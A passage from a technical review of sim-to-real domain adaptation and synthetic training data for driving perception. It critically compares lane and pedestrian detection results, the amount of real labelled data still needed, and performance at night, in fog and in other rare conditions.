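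The method from Bhardwaj and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy on TuLane with ResNet-18, higher than any method in CARLANE with that backbone, but they do not report how many lines it missed or falsely detected. Rewarding confidence can also reinforce errors, as in self-training. And the detector on the road would no longer be exactly the one that engineers tested.

Comparisons on the other two datasets need care because Gebele and colleagues revised their paper in August 2023. For example, Bhardwaj and colleagues quote 91.57% as CARLANE's best adapted accuracy on MuLane, but the current version of the CARLANE paper gives 82.93%. The TuLane figures did not change.

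### Generated video as extra training data

More recent work uses large generative models to add weather and darkness to scenes with labelled lanes. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos video models to driving. They took the labelled road map of each real clip, drew its lane lines, road edges and vehicles as simple shapes in every frame, and used the model to turn the drawings into realistic video. Unlike depth maps, these drawings include the painted lines. A language model rewrote each scene's description to specify rain, snow, fog or night.

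The team trained a 3D lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without generated ones, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. For comparison, they also trained it with ordinary image effects that imitate rain, fog and darkness. These are the F1 scores, using the better of two mixing ratios in each case:

| Real test clips | Real training clips only | With ordinary effects | With generated clips |
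|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.581 |

The generated clips helped in every condition, but the simple effects produced about half of each gain. The benefit also shrank as the team added real data. In fog, generated clips raised the F1 score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% with 20,000. Ren and colleagues attribute this to saturation and expect more varied generated scenes to help further.

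This experiment differs from CARLANE's because training always included real labelled clips. The generator had also learned from 750 hours of labelled real driving, far more than the detector was trained on. The experiment therefore shows that generated video can supplement real data, but not that it can replace it. The team used another model to discard clips with visible glitches, such as vanishing objects, but did not instruct it to check whether the lane lines were in the right place.

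### Wet, worn and missing markings

TuSimple is of little use for testing how well detectors handle bad markings. Gebele and colleagues note that its images come mostly from good or medium conditions, with little variety in weather or time of day, and they advise care when testing TuLane-trained detectors in a full-size car. Hu and colleagues tested on the same fair-weather highways. Ren and colleagues tested on real rain and fog but did not score worn or missing lines separately.

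CULane, a larger set of real road images, has a separate category for roads with no visible line, where annotators mark the lanes from context. *Multi-level Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection* (2022) reports F1 scores for a detector trained on real TuSimple images and tested on CULane. No simulation was involved, so the results show how far success on TuSimple carries over to harder roads:

| CULane test images | No adaptation | Adapted | Trained on CULane |
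|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.305 | 0.384 | 0.738 |
| Night | 0.196 | 0.274 | 0.691 |
| No visible line | 0.185 | 0.213 | 0.466 |

Adaptation closed 18% of the overall gap and 10% of the gap on roads with no visible line, but it increased the number of false lines at crossroads from 7,405 to 11,386. DACCA did somewhat better, scoring 0.419 overall and 0.245 where no line was visible, but it also drew more false lines at crossroads than the unadapted detector. A detector adapted from simulation to TuSimple would probably show a similar drop on these roads, although neither team tested one.

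*HG-Lane* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pretrained diffusion models to turn clear CULane images into snow, rain, fog, dusk and night scenes. It combines the original lane labels with an edge map to keep the lane lines in place. Compared with training on the same total number of clear images, adding the generated images raised a detector's F1 score from 0.518 to 0.849 in snow and from 0.627 to 0.916 at night.

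But the snow and night images in this test came from the same generator, so the detector may partly have learned the generator's style. It scored 0.916 on both the night images and the clear daytime images, which supports this suspicion. On real CULane images, the detector trained on CULane scored 0.919 in normal conditions and 0.691 at night. The two experiments used different detectors, but the contrast suggests that the generated night images are much easier than real ones.

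## How much does adaptation help pedestrian detection?

In the most informative experiment on driving images, a detector trained on simulated images missed 24% of pedestrians without adaptation and 10% with it. A detector trained on labelled real images missed 4%. Such evidence is scarce, partly because a standard benchmark for transferring object detectors from simulation to reality tests them only on cars.

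### Why pedestrians are hard to simulate

A pedestrian's outline changes with every step and depends on the person's build, clothing and bags, whereas a car keeps its shape as it moves and a lane line is little more than a strip of paint. People in crowds also hide parts of one another. Pedestrians also take up little of the image. In an image 800 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, someone 40 metres away is about 18 pixels tall and 5 wide, a third of the area of a car's rear at the same distance.

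Modelling this variety takes a lot of work, so simulated datasets often reuse a few bodies. *UnrealEvent* used a single pedestrian model and suggests this may be one reason its detector did worse on pedestrians than on vehicles. Bhowmick and colleagues put many generated faces on one body, but in the same example image, a face 20 cm high covers only about 4 pixels at 20 metres. Their face generator was trained on about 24,000 faces, including 35 of people over 70.

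Chen and Kuo had to build their own pedestrians for two LiDAR junctions, and made them all between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall, which excludes most children. For Los Angeles, one of their rules cut a detection's score by 70% if its highest laser point was below 1.2 metres. They intended the rule for clutter such as bollards and shrubs, but it would also apply to a small child.

### The standard benchmark covers only cars

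A standard test of adaptation uses SIM10K, 10,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, as the source domain and Cityscapes as the target. In an early paper, *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (2018), aligning the features of whole images and of proposed objects raised the AP for cars from 0.301 to 0.390. The test could not include pedestrians because SIM10K has boxes only for its 58,701 cars, although Cityscapes also has labels for people.

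Three papers from 2026 still report only car scores on this benchmark: *CGSA*, *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* and *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization*. A better score therefore doesn't show that a method helps detect pedestrians. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) explain in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that better classification cannot recover an object if the detector never proposed its region. A test on cars doesn't measure how many pedestrians a detector misses in this way.

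The 2018 paper's fog experiment suggests that gains can differ between cars and people. It adapted a detector from clear Cityscapes images to the same scenes with artificial fog, where both classes are labelled. The AP for cars rose by 0.134, from 0.271 to 0.405, while the AP for people rose by 0.072, from 0.178 to 0.250. The relative gains were closer, at 49% and 40%. But the people in both sets of images were real, so the experiment did not test simulated pedestrians.

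Even the result for cars may not be reliable. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection using Forward-Backward Cyclic Adaptation* (2020) notes that the 2018 method lowered AP by 0.004 when another team reproduced it. That team's adapted detector scored 0.342, which implies that its unadapted detector scored 0.346, well above the original baseline of 0.301. About half of the disagreement therefore came from the stronger baseline.

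### People and cars in four simulated datasets

*RealDriveSim* gives separate scores for people and cars. Its authors trained the same type of detector on four simulated datasets and tested it on real images without any adaptation. SHIFT comes from CARLA, and VIPER from Grand Theft Auto V. These are the AP50 scores:

| Simulated training data | Cityscapes: people | Cityscapes: cars | BDD100K: people | BDD100K: cars |
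|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 0.277 | 0.298 | 0.173 | 0.268 |
| SHIFT | 0.398 | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| Synscapes | 0.616 | 0.743 | 0.316 | 0.395 |
| RealDriveSim | 0.564 | 0.676 | 0.278 | 0.449 |

The detector did worse on people than on cars in seven of the eight comparisons. The choice of simulated data also made a large difference. On Cityscapes, the score for people was 0.339 higher with Synscapes than with VIPER. Synscapes imitates Cityscapes, though, and its advantage was smaller on BDD100K.

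RealDriveSim had the best average score over all eight classes on both real datasets, but Synscapes was better for detecting people on both. An engineer who chose the training data by average score would have got a worse pedestrian detector. SHIFT almost matched Synscapes for people on BDD100K, even though its CARLA scenes look artificial.

Further training on labelled real images removed most of the differences. The scores for people then ranged from 0.663 to 0.686 on Cityscapes and from 0.355 to 0.382 on BDD100K. The experiment did not include a detector trained only on real images, so we can't tell how much the simulated data contributed to these scores.

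### Game images against other real datasets

An earlier study appeared to show that simulated pedestrians could be better training data than real ones. Ciampi, Messina and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual to Real Adaptation of Pedestrian Detectors*, introduced ViPeD, a set of about 500,000 labelled images from Grand Theft Auto V. The images came from an existing dataset that gave the positions of each person's joints but no boxes. A box drawn tightly around the joints is too small, because the body extends beyond them. The team corrected the height with the formula

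body height = joint height + α / distance

where both heights are in pixels. They found α by measuring 50 pedestrians by hand, and widened each box in proportion.

They then trained detectors on different datasets and tested each on real scenes from datasets it had not trained on. MOT17Det and MOT19Det contain crowded scenes suited to surveillance research, while the CityPersons images come from a moving car. The scores are AP at an IoU of 0.5:

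| Training data | Tested on CityPersons (driving) | Tested on MOT17Det | Tested on MOT19Det |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViPeD | 0.516 | 0.721 | 0.629 |
| ViPeD and COCO people, mixed | 0.546 | 0.733 | 0.582 |
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.546 | 0.636 | 0.466 |
| CityPersons | – | 0.710 | 0.488 |
| MOT17Det | 0.571 | – | 0.605 |
| MOT19Det | 0.419 | 0.618 | – |

Detectors trained on the simulated ViPeD dataset outperformed those trained on any of the real datasets in the two surveillance tests. Ciampi and colleagues attribute this to ViPeD's size and variety, and conclude that simulated data generalised better to unseen scenes in most cases. It did not do so on CityPersons, the only one of the three tests that represents driving.

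The ViPeD detector also started from a network pretrained on COCO, so it had already learned from real photographs of people. On CityPersons, a detector trained only on COCO scored 0.546, while the ViPeD detector scored 0.516. Mixing real COCO images into ViPeD's training raised its score to 0.546, the same as COCO alone, so the simulated pedestrians gave no measurable improvement on driving images.

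The study's two adaptation methods don't change this conclusion. Both used labelled real images, one for further training and the other to make up a third of each training batch. With labels from the target datasets, they reached up to 0.89 on MOT17Det and 0.80 on MOT19Det, close to the best published detectors. Ciampi and colleagues did not try this on CityPersons, and they state that their main interest was video surveillance.

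### Learning body parts

The German project KI Absicherung ("AI Safeguarding") generated simulated images specifically for pedestrian detection. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster used them to develop ConDA, which combines body-part recognition with self-training on unlabelled real images (*Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts*, 2023).

A simulator can automatically label every pixel of a person as head, torso, arm or leg. ConDA's network describes each place in an image with 64 numbers, and also learns 64 reference numbers for each body part. Training moves the numbers for an arm towards the arm's reference numbers and keeps those for other parts and the background away from them. The network then rejects any detection box that contains no body-part pixels. ConDA also paints random textures over bodies and backgrounds and varies the brightness, contrast and blur to make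 the network rely less on simulated textures.

ConDA trains on real street images only after this. A frozen copy of the network labels the images, so mistakes the student network makes later cannot affect the pseudo-labels. Boxes that score above 0.6 become pseudo-labels, places that score below 0.1 count as background, and training ignores everything in between.

The team tested the detectors on CityPersons. The last two columns give the number of pedestrians missed per 100 when the detector may raise one false alarm per image:

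| Training | Log-average miss rate | Missed, "reasonable" subset | Missed, almost unobstructed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-only, plain detector | 39.6% | 23.7 | 18.5 |
| Simulation-only, body-part references | 34.0% | 21.5 | 14.2 |
| The same, with random textures and a gentler start to training | 28.7% | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| ConDA | 23.0% | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| Real-trained, plain detector | 9.6% | 3.9 | 5.5 |
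| Real-trained, body-part labels | 9.0% | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Compared with the plain detectors, ConDA closed 69% of the gap in missed pedestrians on the reasonable subset, and 55% of the gap in the log-average miss rate. Most of the improvement came before training used any real street images. The detector missed 13.7 fewer pedestrians per 100, and self-training on real images accounted for only 3.1 of those.

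The figures of 24, 10 and 4 missed pedestrians per 100 cover only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues don't give a distance in metres, but the Cityscapes camera, which took the CityPersons images, has a focal length of about 2,260 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall is 50 pixels tall at about 77 metres. The 10 in every 100 people that ConDA missed could have been anywhere up to about that distance, and we can't tell how many were close enough to need emergency braking. Anyone more than 35% hidden, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked car, may not be counted at all.

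One false alarm per image is also a lenient limit. A system that processes ten images a second would produce ten false alarms a second before any filtering. ConDA misses more people when fewer false alarms are allowed, which is why its log-average miss rate is 23%.

Feifel and colleagues conclude that ConDA nearly matches leading detectors on the easier subsets. For people who were almost unobstructed, it did slightly better than the plain detector trained on real data, but it missed more than twice as many people as the detector trained on real data with body-part labels. The team chose the pseudo-label thresholds by experiment and reported results on the CityPersons validation images. If they used those images for both, the results are somewhat optimistic.

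### Adding simulated people to real streets

Simulated pedestrians can also supplement real images. In *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025) inserted one to five 3D pedestrians into each of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The work is older than its 2025 date, because *Attention-based Adversarial Appearance Learning of Augmented Pedestrians* (2021) cites it.

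Their software used stereo images to estimate where the ground was, found free space on roads and pavements, and drew each person from the original camera's viewpoint. An image translator with Savkin's separate discriminators for people and background then adjusted the colour and lighting.

The team trained a network to outline each person and tested it on 500 real images. With the inserted pedestrians, its AP50 for people rose from 0.677 to 0.742, and its AP averaged over stricter overlap thresholds rose from 0.330 to 0.356. For another network, which marks the pixels that belong to people without separating individuals, the IoU for people barely changed, from 77.1% to 77.3%.

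Savkin and colleagues did not report a test with inserted pedestrians but without the translation step, so the gain could have come mostly from having more people in the training images rather than from adaptation. Other researchers keep the real people and change only the conditions around them. For example, *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes training on generated night images that reuse the labels of daytime photographs.

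### Why the studies disagree

Ciampi and colleagues found that training on simulated images could work better than training on real ones, while Feifel and colleagues' plain simulation-trained detector missed six times as many people as their real-trained one. The studies used different baselines, however. Feifel and colleagues' real-trained detector was trained on the same dataset that supplied the test images. Ciampi and colleagues always tested on a different dataset from the one used for training, so their real-trained detectors also faced a domain gap.

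Distance may explain part of ViPeD's poor result on CityPersons. Ciampi and colleagues deleted the labels of people more than 40 metres from the camera, because human annotators of MOT17Det rarely label anyone that far away. But the people stayed in the images, so training treated them as background. Removing these labels suited the surveillance tests, but CityPersons includes people who are much farther away.

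Results also depend on the detector. In Feifel and colleagues' experiments, random textures and the gentler start together reduced the main network's log-average miss rate from 34.0% to 28.7%. The gentler start on its own increased it to 39.4%. Two networks with different backbones did not benefit from the combined changes, with miss rates of 33.0% and 35.7%.

Simulated data can look better than it is when the real-trained baseline had few images to learn from. *MixUDA* adapted a detector from 9,683 simulated images to real images of people seen from drones. With one type of detector, the adapted version had an AP of 0.234, slightly above the real-trained baseline's 0.229. But that baseline had only 1,025 training images, all from two videos, and its AP50 was higher than the adapted detector's, at 0.553 compared with 0.514. AP50 matters more for braking because it depends more on whether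 the detector finds the person at all, while AP here averages over stricter overlap thresholds and so gives higher scores to tight boxes.

The baseline that missed 4 pedestrians per 100 on CityPersons was also trained on only about 3,000 images. A carmaker with more labelled images could probably train a better detector, and adaptation would then have to close a larger gap.

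## How much labelled real data is still needed?

A few thousand labelled real images can greatly improve a detector trained in simulation. In some experiments, though, a detector trained on those real images alone does just as well, so the simulated data gives no measurable benefit.

### Four ways to train

An engineer with simulated data and some labelled real images can train on either alone or on both. The two ways to use both are to train on the simulated data first and then on the real images, which is called fine-tuning, or to mix them in a single training run.

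To measure what simulated data adds, researchers have to compare detectors trained on the same real images, with and without the simulated data. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* lacks this comparison. Fine-tuning its CARLA-trained vehicle detector on 500 real images raised the average IoU from 0.538 to 0.888. The version trained only on everyday photographs scored 0.799 without that fine-tuning. With it, that version might also have reached 0.888, which would mean the CARLA data added nothing.

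Other studies keep the total number of images fixed and replace real ones with simulated ones. Their results show how much accuracy an engineer loses by labelling fewer real images, but not whether simulated images are worth adding to the real ones. A detector trained on 3,000 real and 3,000 simulated images could do worse than one trained on 6,000 real images and still do better than one trained on only the 3,000 real images.

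Polley, Boualili and colleagues (2025), in *2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure*, kept the real images the same. They trained a vehicle detector for roadside cameras on 218,223 CARLA images, on 3,915 real images, or on both. In the version shown here, every detector started from a network pretrained on Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs. These are the AP50 scores on real images:

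| Training | Same cameras as in training | New camera | Night and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Real only | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Simulated, then real | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Simulated, then a mix of both | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The simulated data did not change AP50 for cameras that had supplied training images, but it made a large difference at night and in rain, because the training images from the team's own cameras showed only dry daytime scenes.

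Pretraining on everyday photographs had already provided some of the benefit that simulation might otherwise provide. When Polley and colleagues started from an untrained network, the real-only detector scored 0.39 on the new camera, and training on CARLA first raised that to 0.82. With the Open Images start, the real-only detector reached 0.82 without any CARLA images. The choice of photographs also matters, since CARLA training still improved a detector that started from COCO, from 0.73 to 0.83. The study did not include pedestrians.

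### When simulated data adds nothing

*UnrealEvent* makes the same kind of comparison for pedestrians and vehicles. Fine-tuning its event-camera detector on 2,436 real images raised AP50 from 0.059 to 0.356 for pedestrians and from 0.074 to 0.606 for vehicles. The images came from eTraM, a set of traffic-monitoring recordings. The team froze the detector's backbone, so only the later layers could change.

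These gains look like a success for simulation followed by a little real data. But the team also trained a detector from scratch on the same real images:

| Training | Mean AP50, pedestrians and vehicles |
|---|---|
| Real only | 0.501 |
| Simulated, then real, with the backbone frozen | 0.481 |
| Simulated, then real, with all layers trained | 0.496 |

The real images account for the improvement. With all layers trained, the detector that started from simulation scored 0.005 lower than the real-only one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.040 lower to 0.024 higher, so starting from simulation may have helped or hurt slightly. With the backbone frozen, it scored lower, and the upper end of the interval was just below zero.

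The comparison averages the results for pedestrians and vehicles, so a loss for vehicles could hide a benefit for pedestrians. That seems unlikely because the simulation contained six vehicle models and only one pedestrian. The team attributes the lack of benefit to its particular models and sensor settings, and still considers the approach sound.

### Adding simulated images to real ones

Results from ordinary cameras are more encouraging. Besides the KITTI gain described earlier, Bhowmick and colleagues raised AP50 on BDD100K from 0.673 to 0.700 by adding 6,000 simulated images to 6,000 real ones. They present these as pedestrian results, but an earlier paper with the same training mixes, Özeren and Bhowmick's *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks* (2025), averaged its scores over pedestrians and cars. If Bhowmick and colleagues did the same, the gain for pedestrians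 alone could be larger or smaller than reported. Özeren and Bhowmick also point out that carmakers train on far more than 6,000 images, and that nobody knows whether the benefit would hold at that scale.

In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) tested how much simulated data to add to real training images. They filmed 85 km of roads in one county in Henan province and built similar scenes in a game engine, including electric tricycles and market stalls. They trained 13 detectors on 4,200 real images, alone or with 2,100 or 4,200 simulated ones. Adding 2,100 simulated images gave the best result, raising one detector's mean AP from 0.733 to 0.758. They conclude that the best ratio is one simulated image for every two real ones.

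The study's full results support that conclusion only weakly. With 2,100 simulated images, five of the 13 detectors improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same, and the average fell slightly. With 4,200, twelve got worse, by as much as 0.050. All 13 had already been trained on COCO photographs, which may have left less for the simulated images to add. An engineer who used the recommended ratio with a different detector would have been more likely to lose accuracy than gain it. The study reports scores for people only at that ratio, so it doesn't show whether the simulated images helped detect pedestrians.

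### Replacing real images

Tan, Pavan Kumar B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, replaced simulated event-camera training recordings with real ones in steps of one seventh, keeping the total at about 2,300 seconds. On real recordings made by day and night, AP50 rose almost linearly, from 0.112 with no real data to 0.361 with six sevenths. The first step added 0.052 and the last added 0.056. The team did not train on the real portions alone, so the results do not show whether the simulated recordings raised AP50, lowered it or had no effect.

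Replacing real data reduced accuracy even more in one of Bhowmick and colleagues' tests. A detector trained on 6,000 KITTI images had an AP50 of 0.880, and replacing half of them with simulated images reduced it to 0.451. This result may be unreliable, because the LiDAR scores from the same set of tests conflict with the paper's main results. A LiDAR detector trained only on KITTI scored 0.480 with 4,000 scans in the main experiment but 0.130 with 6,000 in the replacement test.

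Lim and colleagues lost far less accuracy when they replaced real images of two South Korean districts with generated ones. A vehicle detector's mean AP fell from 0.376 to 0.361 with half of the real images replaced, and to 0.339 with no real images. The generated images were unusually close substitutes because each one recreated a real image, and its appearance came from a diffusion model trained on those same real recordings. The simulator's own images of the same scenes gave a mean AP of only 0.069.

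The team also generated images of new simulated drives through the districts, which required no new recording or labelling. It then tested two other detectors on real images from the districts:

| Training data | Mean AP, DETR3D | Mean AP, PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the test districts | 0.488 | 0.552 |
| Real, from other places | 0.400 | 0.506 |
| Generated, new drives only | 0.294 | 0.344 |
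| Generated, new drives and recreated ones | 0.455 | 0.491 |
| Real from other places, plus all generated images | 0.510 | 0.558 |

The combination in the last row slightly outperformed real data from the test districts, although it used about four times as many images. Lim and colleagues present it as a way to avoid collecting and labelling data at each new site, but in this experiment the diffusion model was trained on about 24,000 labelled images of the test districts, the same images used to train the detector in the first row. Using the new drives alone comes closer to that goal, but it gave worse results than real images from elsewhere and still relied on the same diffusion model. The team has not shown that a model trained in one city can produce useful images of another.

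### Why the results differ

Simulated data tends to help more when real data is scarce. In the lane experiment with generated weather described earlier, the benefit shrank as the team added real clips. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), a study of pallet detection, found the most notable improvement when only a tenth of the real images were available. Real data can also be scarce for just one class. *SynthDrive* (2025) added simulated data equal to 20% of a real driving dataset and reports a gain of 2.1% in mean AP, and of 4.0% for motorcycles, which are rare in the real data.

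But *UnrealEvent* found no benefit with 2,436 real images, while Bhowmick and colleagues found one with 6,000. Scarcity cannot explain this difference, and the sensor is a more likely reason. An event camera's output depends heavily on motion and electronic noise, and Tan and colleagues list missing noise and overly regular timing among the faults of CARLA's simulated event camera. Both event-camera studies took their real recordings from eTraM, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across two independent datasets would be.

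Detection in 3D is also more sensitive to errors in simulated geometry. When Bhowmick and colleagues added 4,000 simulated LiDAR scans to 4,000 real ones from A2D2, a German driving dataset, their AP50 fell from 0.344 to 0.275. They attribute the drop to differences in sensor position and laser-point density, which a LiDAR detector relies on directly.

LiDAR data doesn't always have this problem. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) trained a 3D detector on CARLA scans and then fine-tuned it on KITTI. With a small portion of the real training set, it almost matched the real-only detector, and with the full set it did slightly better. *SynthmanticLiDAR* (2025) also reports that networks that label each laser point improved over real-only training. Both studies trained on the real data last instead of mixing it with simulated data throughout, which may be why they avoided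 the loss.

Marcus and colleagues also put much more work into matching KITTI. They copied its sensor layout, let simulated laser pulses pass through car windows and changed the simulator's labels. CARLA's boxes enclose the whole car, but a LiDAR often detects only the near side, and human annotators may draw a tighter box. So they shortened each box by 0.2 metres plus a quarter of the difference between its length and the length covered by laser points. If the points cover 3 metres of a 4.5-metre car, the box is shortened by about 0.58 metres. Marcus and colleagues call this kind of correction crucial for precise detection on real data.

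Outside driving, fine-tuning on real images usually works better than mixing them with simulated ones. Fine-tuning did better in 69 of 89 comparisons in *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025), which did not cover object detection, and in 10 of 12 in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025), where only a small share of the data was real. This is plausibly because a few real images have little influence in a mostly simulated mix, but full influence when training ends on them. However, fine-tuning can make the detector too specialised. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* warns that its fine-tuned system may do worse with cameras mounted at very different angles, even though its CARLA images covered many angles.

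### Why a few real images help so much

*Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* found that the first 10% of real data brought the largest gains, and nobody has fully explained why. In *UnrealEvent*, the detector improved sixfold on pedestrians while its backbone stayed frozen, so the features learned in simulation must have been usable. This may help explain the gains, and it fits the earlier finding that simulation-trained and real-trained networks differ most in their last layers.

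The last layers could still be learning any of several things from real images, such as the sensor's noise, the way annotators draw boxes or how often each kind of object appears. Fine-tuning could also stop the detector relying on a shortcut that worked only in simulation. Any of these would raise AP. One test would be to fine-tune two copies of a detector on the same real images, one with human labels and one with labels drawn by the simulator's rules. If the second copy improved much less, differences in labelling would explain much of the gain. None of these studies included that comparison. The early gain is also not always steep, since Tan and colleagues' results follow a nearly straight line.

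### Labels for choosing and testing

Even a detector trained entirely on simulated data usually depends on real labels. Kumar and Soni's contest prohibited training on real scans, so they used 500 labelled real scans only to choose between versions of their detectors, correct box sizes and set the thresholds for rejecting doubtful pedestrian detections.

Simulated data is a poor substitute for real data in a validation set, which is used to compare versions of a detector during development. Tan and colleagues chose a validation set that was almost half simulated. On that set, the detector trained on five sevenths real data did best, with a mean AP of 0.332, and the one trained on six sevenths real data came last, with 0.122. That last detector did best on the real recordings, so an engineer who relied on the validation set would have rejected it.

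## How do these detectors fare in rare real conditions?

Simulators and generative models can produce almost any rare driving scene, but a detector trained on those scenes may still fail in similar conditions on a real road. Testing this requires labelled real images, which are scarce for rare conditions. The few direct tests suggest that simulated data can help at night and in work zones when it supplements real data, but helps little in fog. For children and partly hidden people, the evidence here comes from detectors trained on real images, many of which do badly.

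Zhu and colleagues placed fruit, snack and general-goods stalls along their simulated rural roads. When they tested their detectors on 517 real images chosen to include all 14 kinds of object in the dataset, stalls were still among the hardest to detect. This fits Hofmeijer and colleagues' warning that nobody can predict every variation a detector will meet.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images with one pedestrian in each, and 100 of the images, or 1%, show thick fog. A detector misses half the pedestrians in fog and 5% of the others. That makes 50 + 495 = 545 misses, or 5.45%, compared with 5% if fog made no difference. An engineer could easily mistake that gap of about half a point for ordinary variation between training runs.

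A more dangerous detector can have a lower average miss rate. For example, a test set might contain 9,900 pedestrians in ordinary images and 100 in fog. If a new version of a detector misses 4% of the pedestrians in ordinary images and all of those in fog, it misses 396 + 100 = 496 pedestrians, or 4.96% overall. It would look like an improvement over an older version with a higher overall miss rate, even if the older version detected some of the pedestrians in fog.

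Children are one rare case in real street images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled 20,115 pedestrians in such images as adults or children, and only 591 (2.9%) were children. On average, eight detectors missed 23.8% of the adults and 43.9% of the children. Because so few of the pedestrians were children, the overall miss rate works out at 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults.

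A benchmark's choice of classes can hide the problem too. nuScenes, a widely used real driving dataset, combines adults, children, police officers and construction workers into one "pedestrian" class that is mostly adults. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) scored the original classes separately. One recent detector had a mean AP of 0.798 on common classes and 0.092 on rare ones. An older detector, CenterPoint, had an AP of 0.001 for children, even after training on all the classes. But these scores count a child labelled as an adult as an error, and a car would probably brake for either. Li and colleagues' miss rates are better evidence about safety because they count any correctly placed person box as a detection.

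### Night

Li and colleagues also compared day and night, again with detectors trained on real images. The average miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night. At night, the miss rate was slightly higher for women (36.6%) than for men (33.2%), although there was almost no difference by day.

The average combines very different results. Four general object detectors missed 7 to 19% of adults at night, while four pedestrian detectors missed 50 to 73%. This is probably because researchers often train pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, which contains only daytime images. If so, much of the loss comes from a lack of night images in training rather than from darkness itself, and adding simulated night scenes might reduce it.

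In Polley and colleagues' roadside experiment, adding simulated CARLA images to real daytime ones greatly improved vehicle detection at night and in rain. Ren and colleagues' generated clips also improved lane detection on real night drives. Neither experiment measured pedestrian detection. How a complete car performs in the dark also depends on its headlights and brakes, which only a track or road test includes.

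### Adding fog to clear images

Many teams avoid building whole scenes and instead add weather to real images that already have labels. The usual formula for fog mixes each pixel's colour with the colour of the fog:

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour

Here t is the share of light from the object that reaches the camera. It equals e^(−βd), where d is the object's distance and β measures the fog's density. Suppose visibility is 100 metres, meaning 5% of the light gets through at that distance. At 50 metres, t is about 0.22. If a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it 140, the difference shrinks from 100 to 22, because most of the light the camera receives from both directions now comes from the fog.

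Mohamed and Huang used this formula in their fog generator, Clear2Fog. The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which a network estimates from the image. These estimates are sometimes wrong, for example at transparent surfaces, so the fog there is too thick or too thin. For LiDAR, the generator calculates the weakened echo from each object and the echo from the fog in front of it. It keeps the stronger echo, so a simulated scan can show fog where a car should be.

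One study trained detectors on 270,000 images from Waymo's public dataset, either clear or with simulated fog, and tested them on 1,140 real foggy images from another dataset. The mean AP was 0.065 after training on clear images, 0.063 after training on fog of one density, and 0.059 after training on mixed densities. Training on simulated fog had improved detection in simulated foggy images, but not in real ones. Training on images from an older fog generator didn't help either, with a mean AP of 0.060, the same as for clear images in that comparison.

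All these scores are so low that something besides fog probably contributed. The real foggy images came from different cameras and places, which could have hidden a small benefit from the simulated fog.

Mohamed and Huang then continued training on part of the real foggy set. A detector trained without simulated fog scored 0.255. Detectors trained first on simulated fog scored lower, between 0.236 and 0.249, but reached between 0.257 and 0.267 when the team made the training steps ten times larger. The best result came from the older generator, whose fog people had found much less realistic. The gain of 0.012 is also optimistic because the team compared step sizes on the same test images that gave the final scores.

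### Several kinds of weather on the same streets

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025), a study from the engineering company Bosch, used ACDC, a dataset of real street images taken at night and in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Because the training and test images came from the same dataset, differences other than weather and lighting had less effect than in the earlier test.

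The team used the CARLA simulator to learn how weather changes an image. CARLA can replay a drive with every car and pedestrian in the same place, first in sunshine and then in fog, rain or darkness. The resulting matched pairs of images are almost impossible to collect on a real street. The team trained an image translator mainly on these pairs, then used it to add bad weather to ACDC's real clear-weather images. CARLA had no snow, so a diffusion model generated the snow.

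For comparison, the team also altered the clear images with simple effects. They imitated rain by making the colours darker and greyer and adding hundreds of short slanted lines, drops on the windscreen and some blur.

In bad weather, an object detector trained on clear and translated images had a mean AP of 0.339. Using the simple effects instead of translation gave 0.333, and using real bad-weather images gave 0.391. Over all conditions, including clear weather, training on real clear images and CARLA's own images gave a mean AP of 0.299, compared with 0.330 with translated images.

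The team also trained a network to label every pixel, and included a version that learned only from clear images. These are its mean IoU scores, in percent, on real images. The generated set combines translated images, diffusion images and simple effects:

| Real test images | Clear images only | With simple effects | With generated set | With real bad-weather images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 83.48 | 83.32 | 83.35 | 85.53 |
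| Rain | 78.65 | 79.51 | 78.98 | 82.35 |
| Snow | 76.97 | 77.79 | 77.85 | 82.54 |
| Night | 57.81 | 60.61 | 60.48 | 62.12 |
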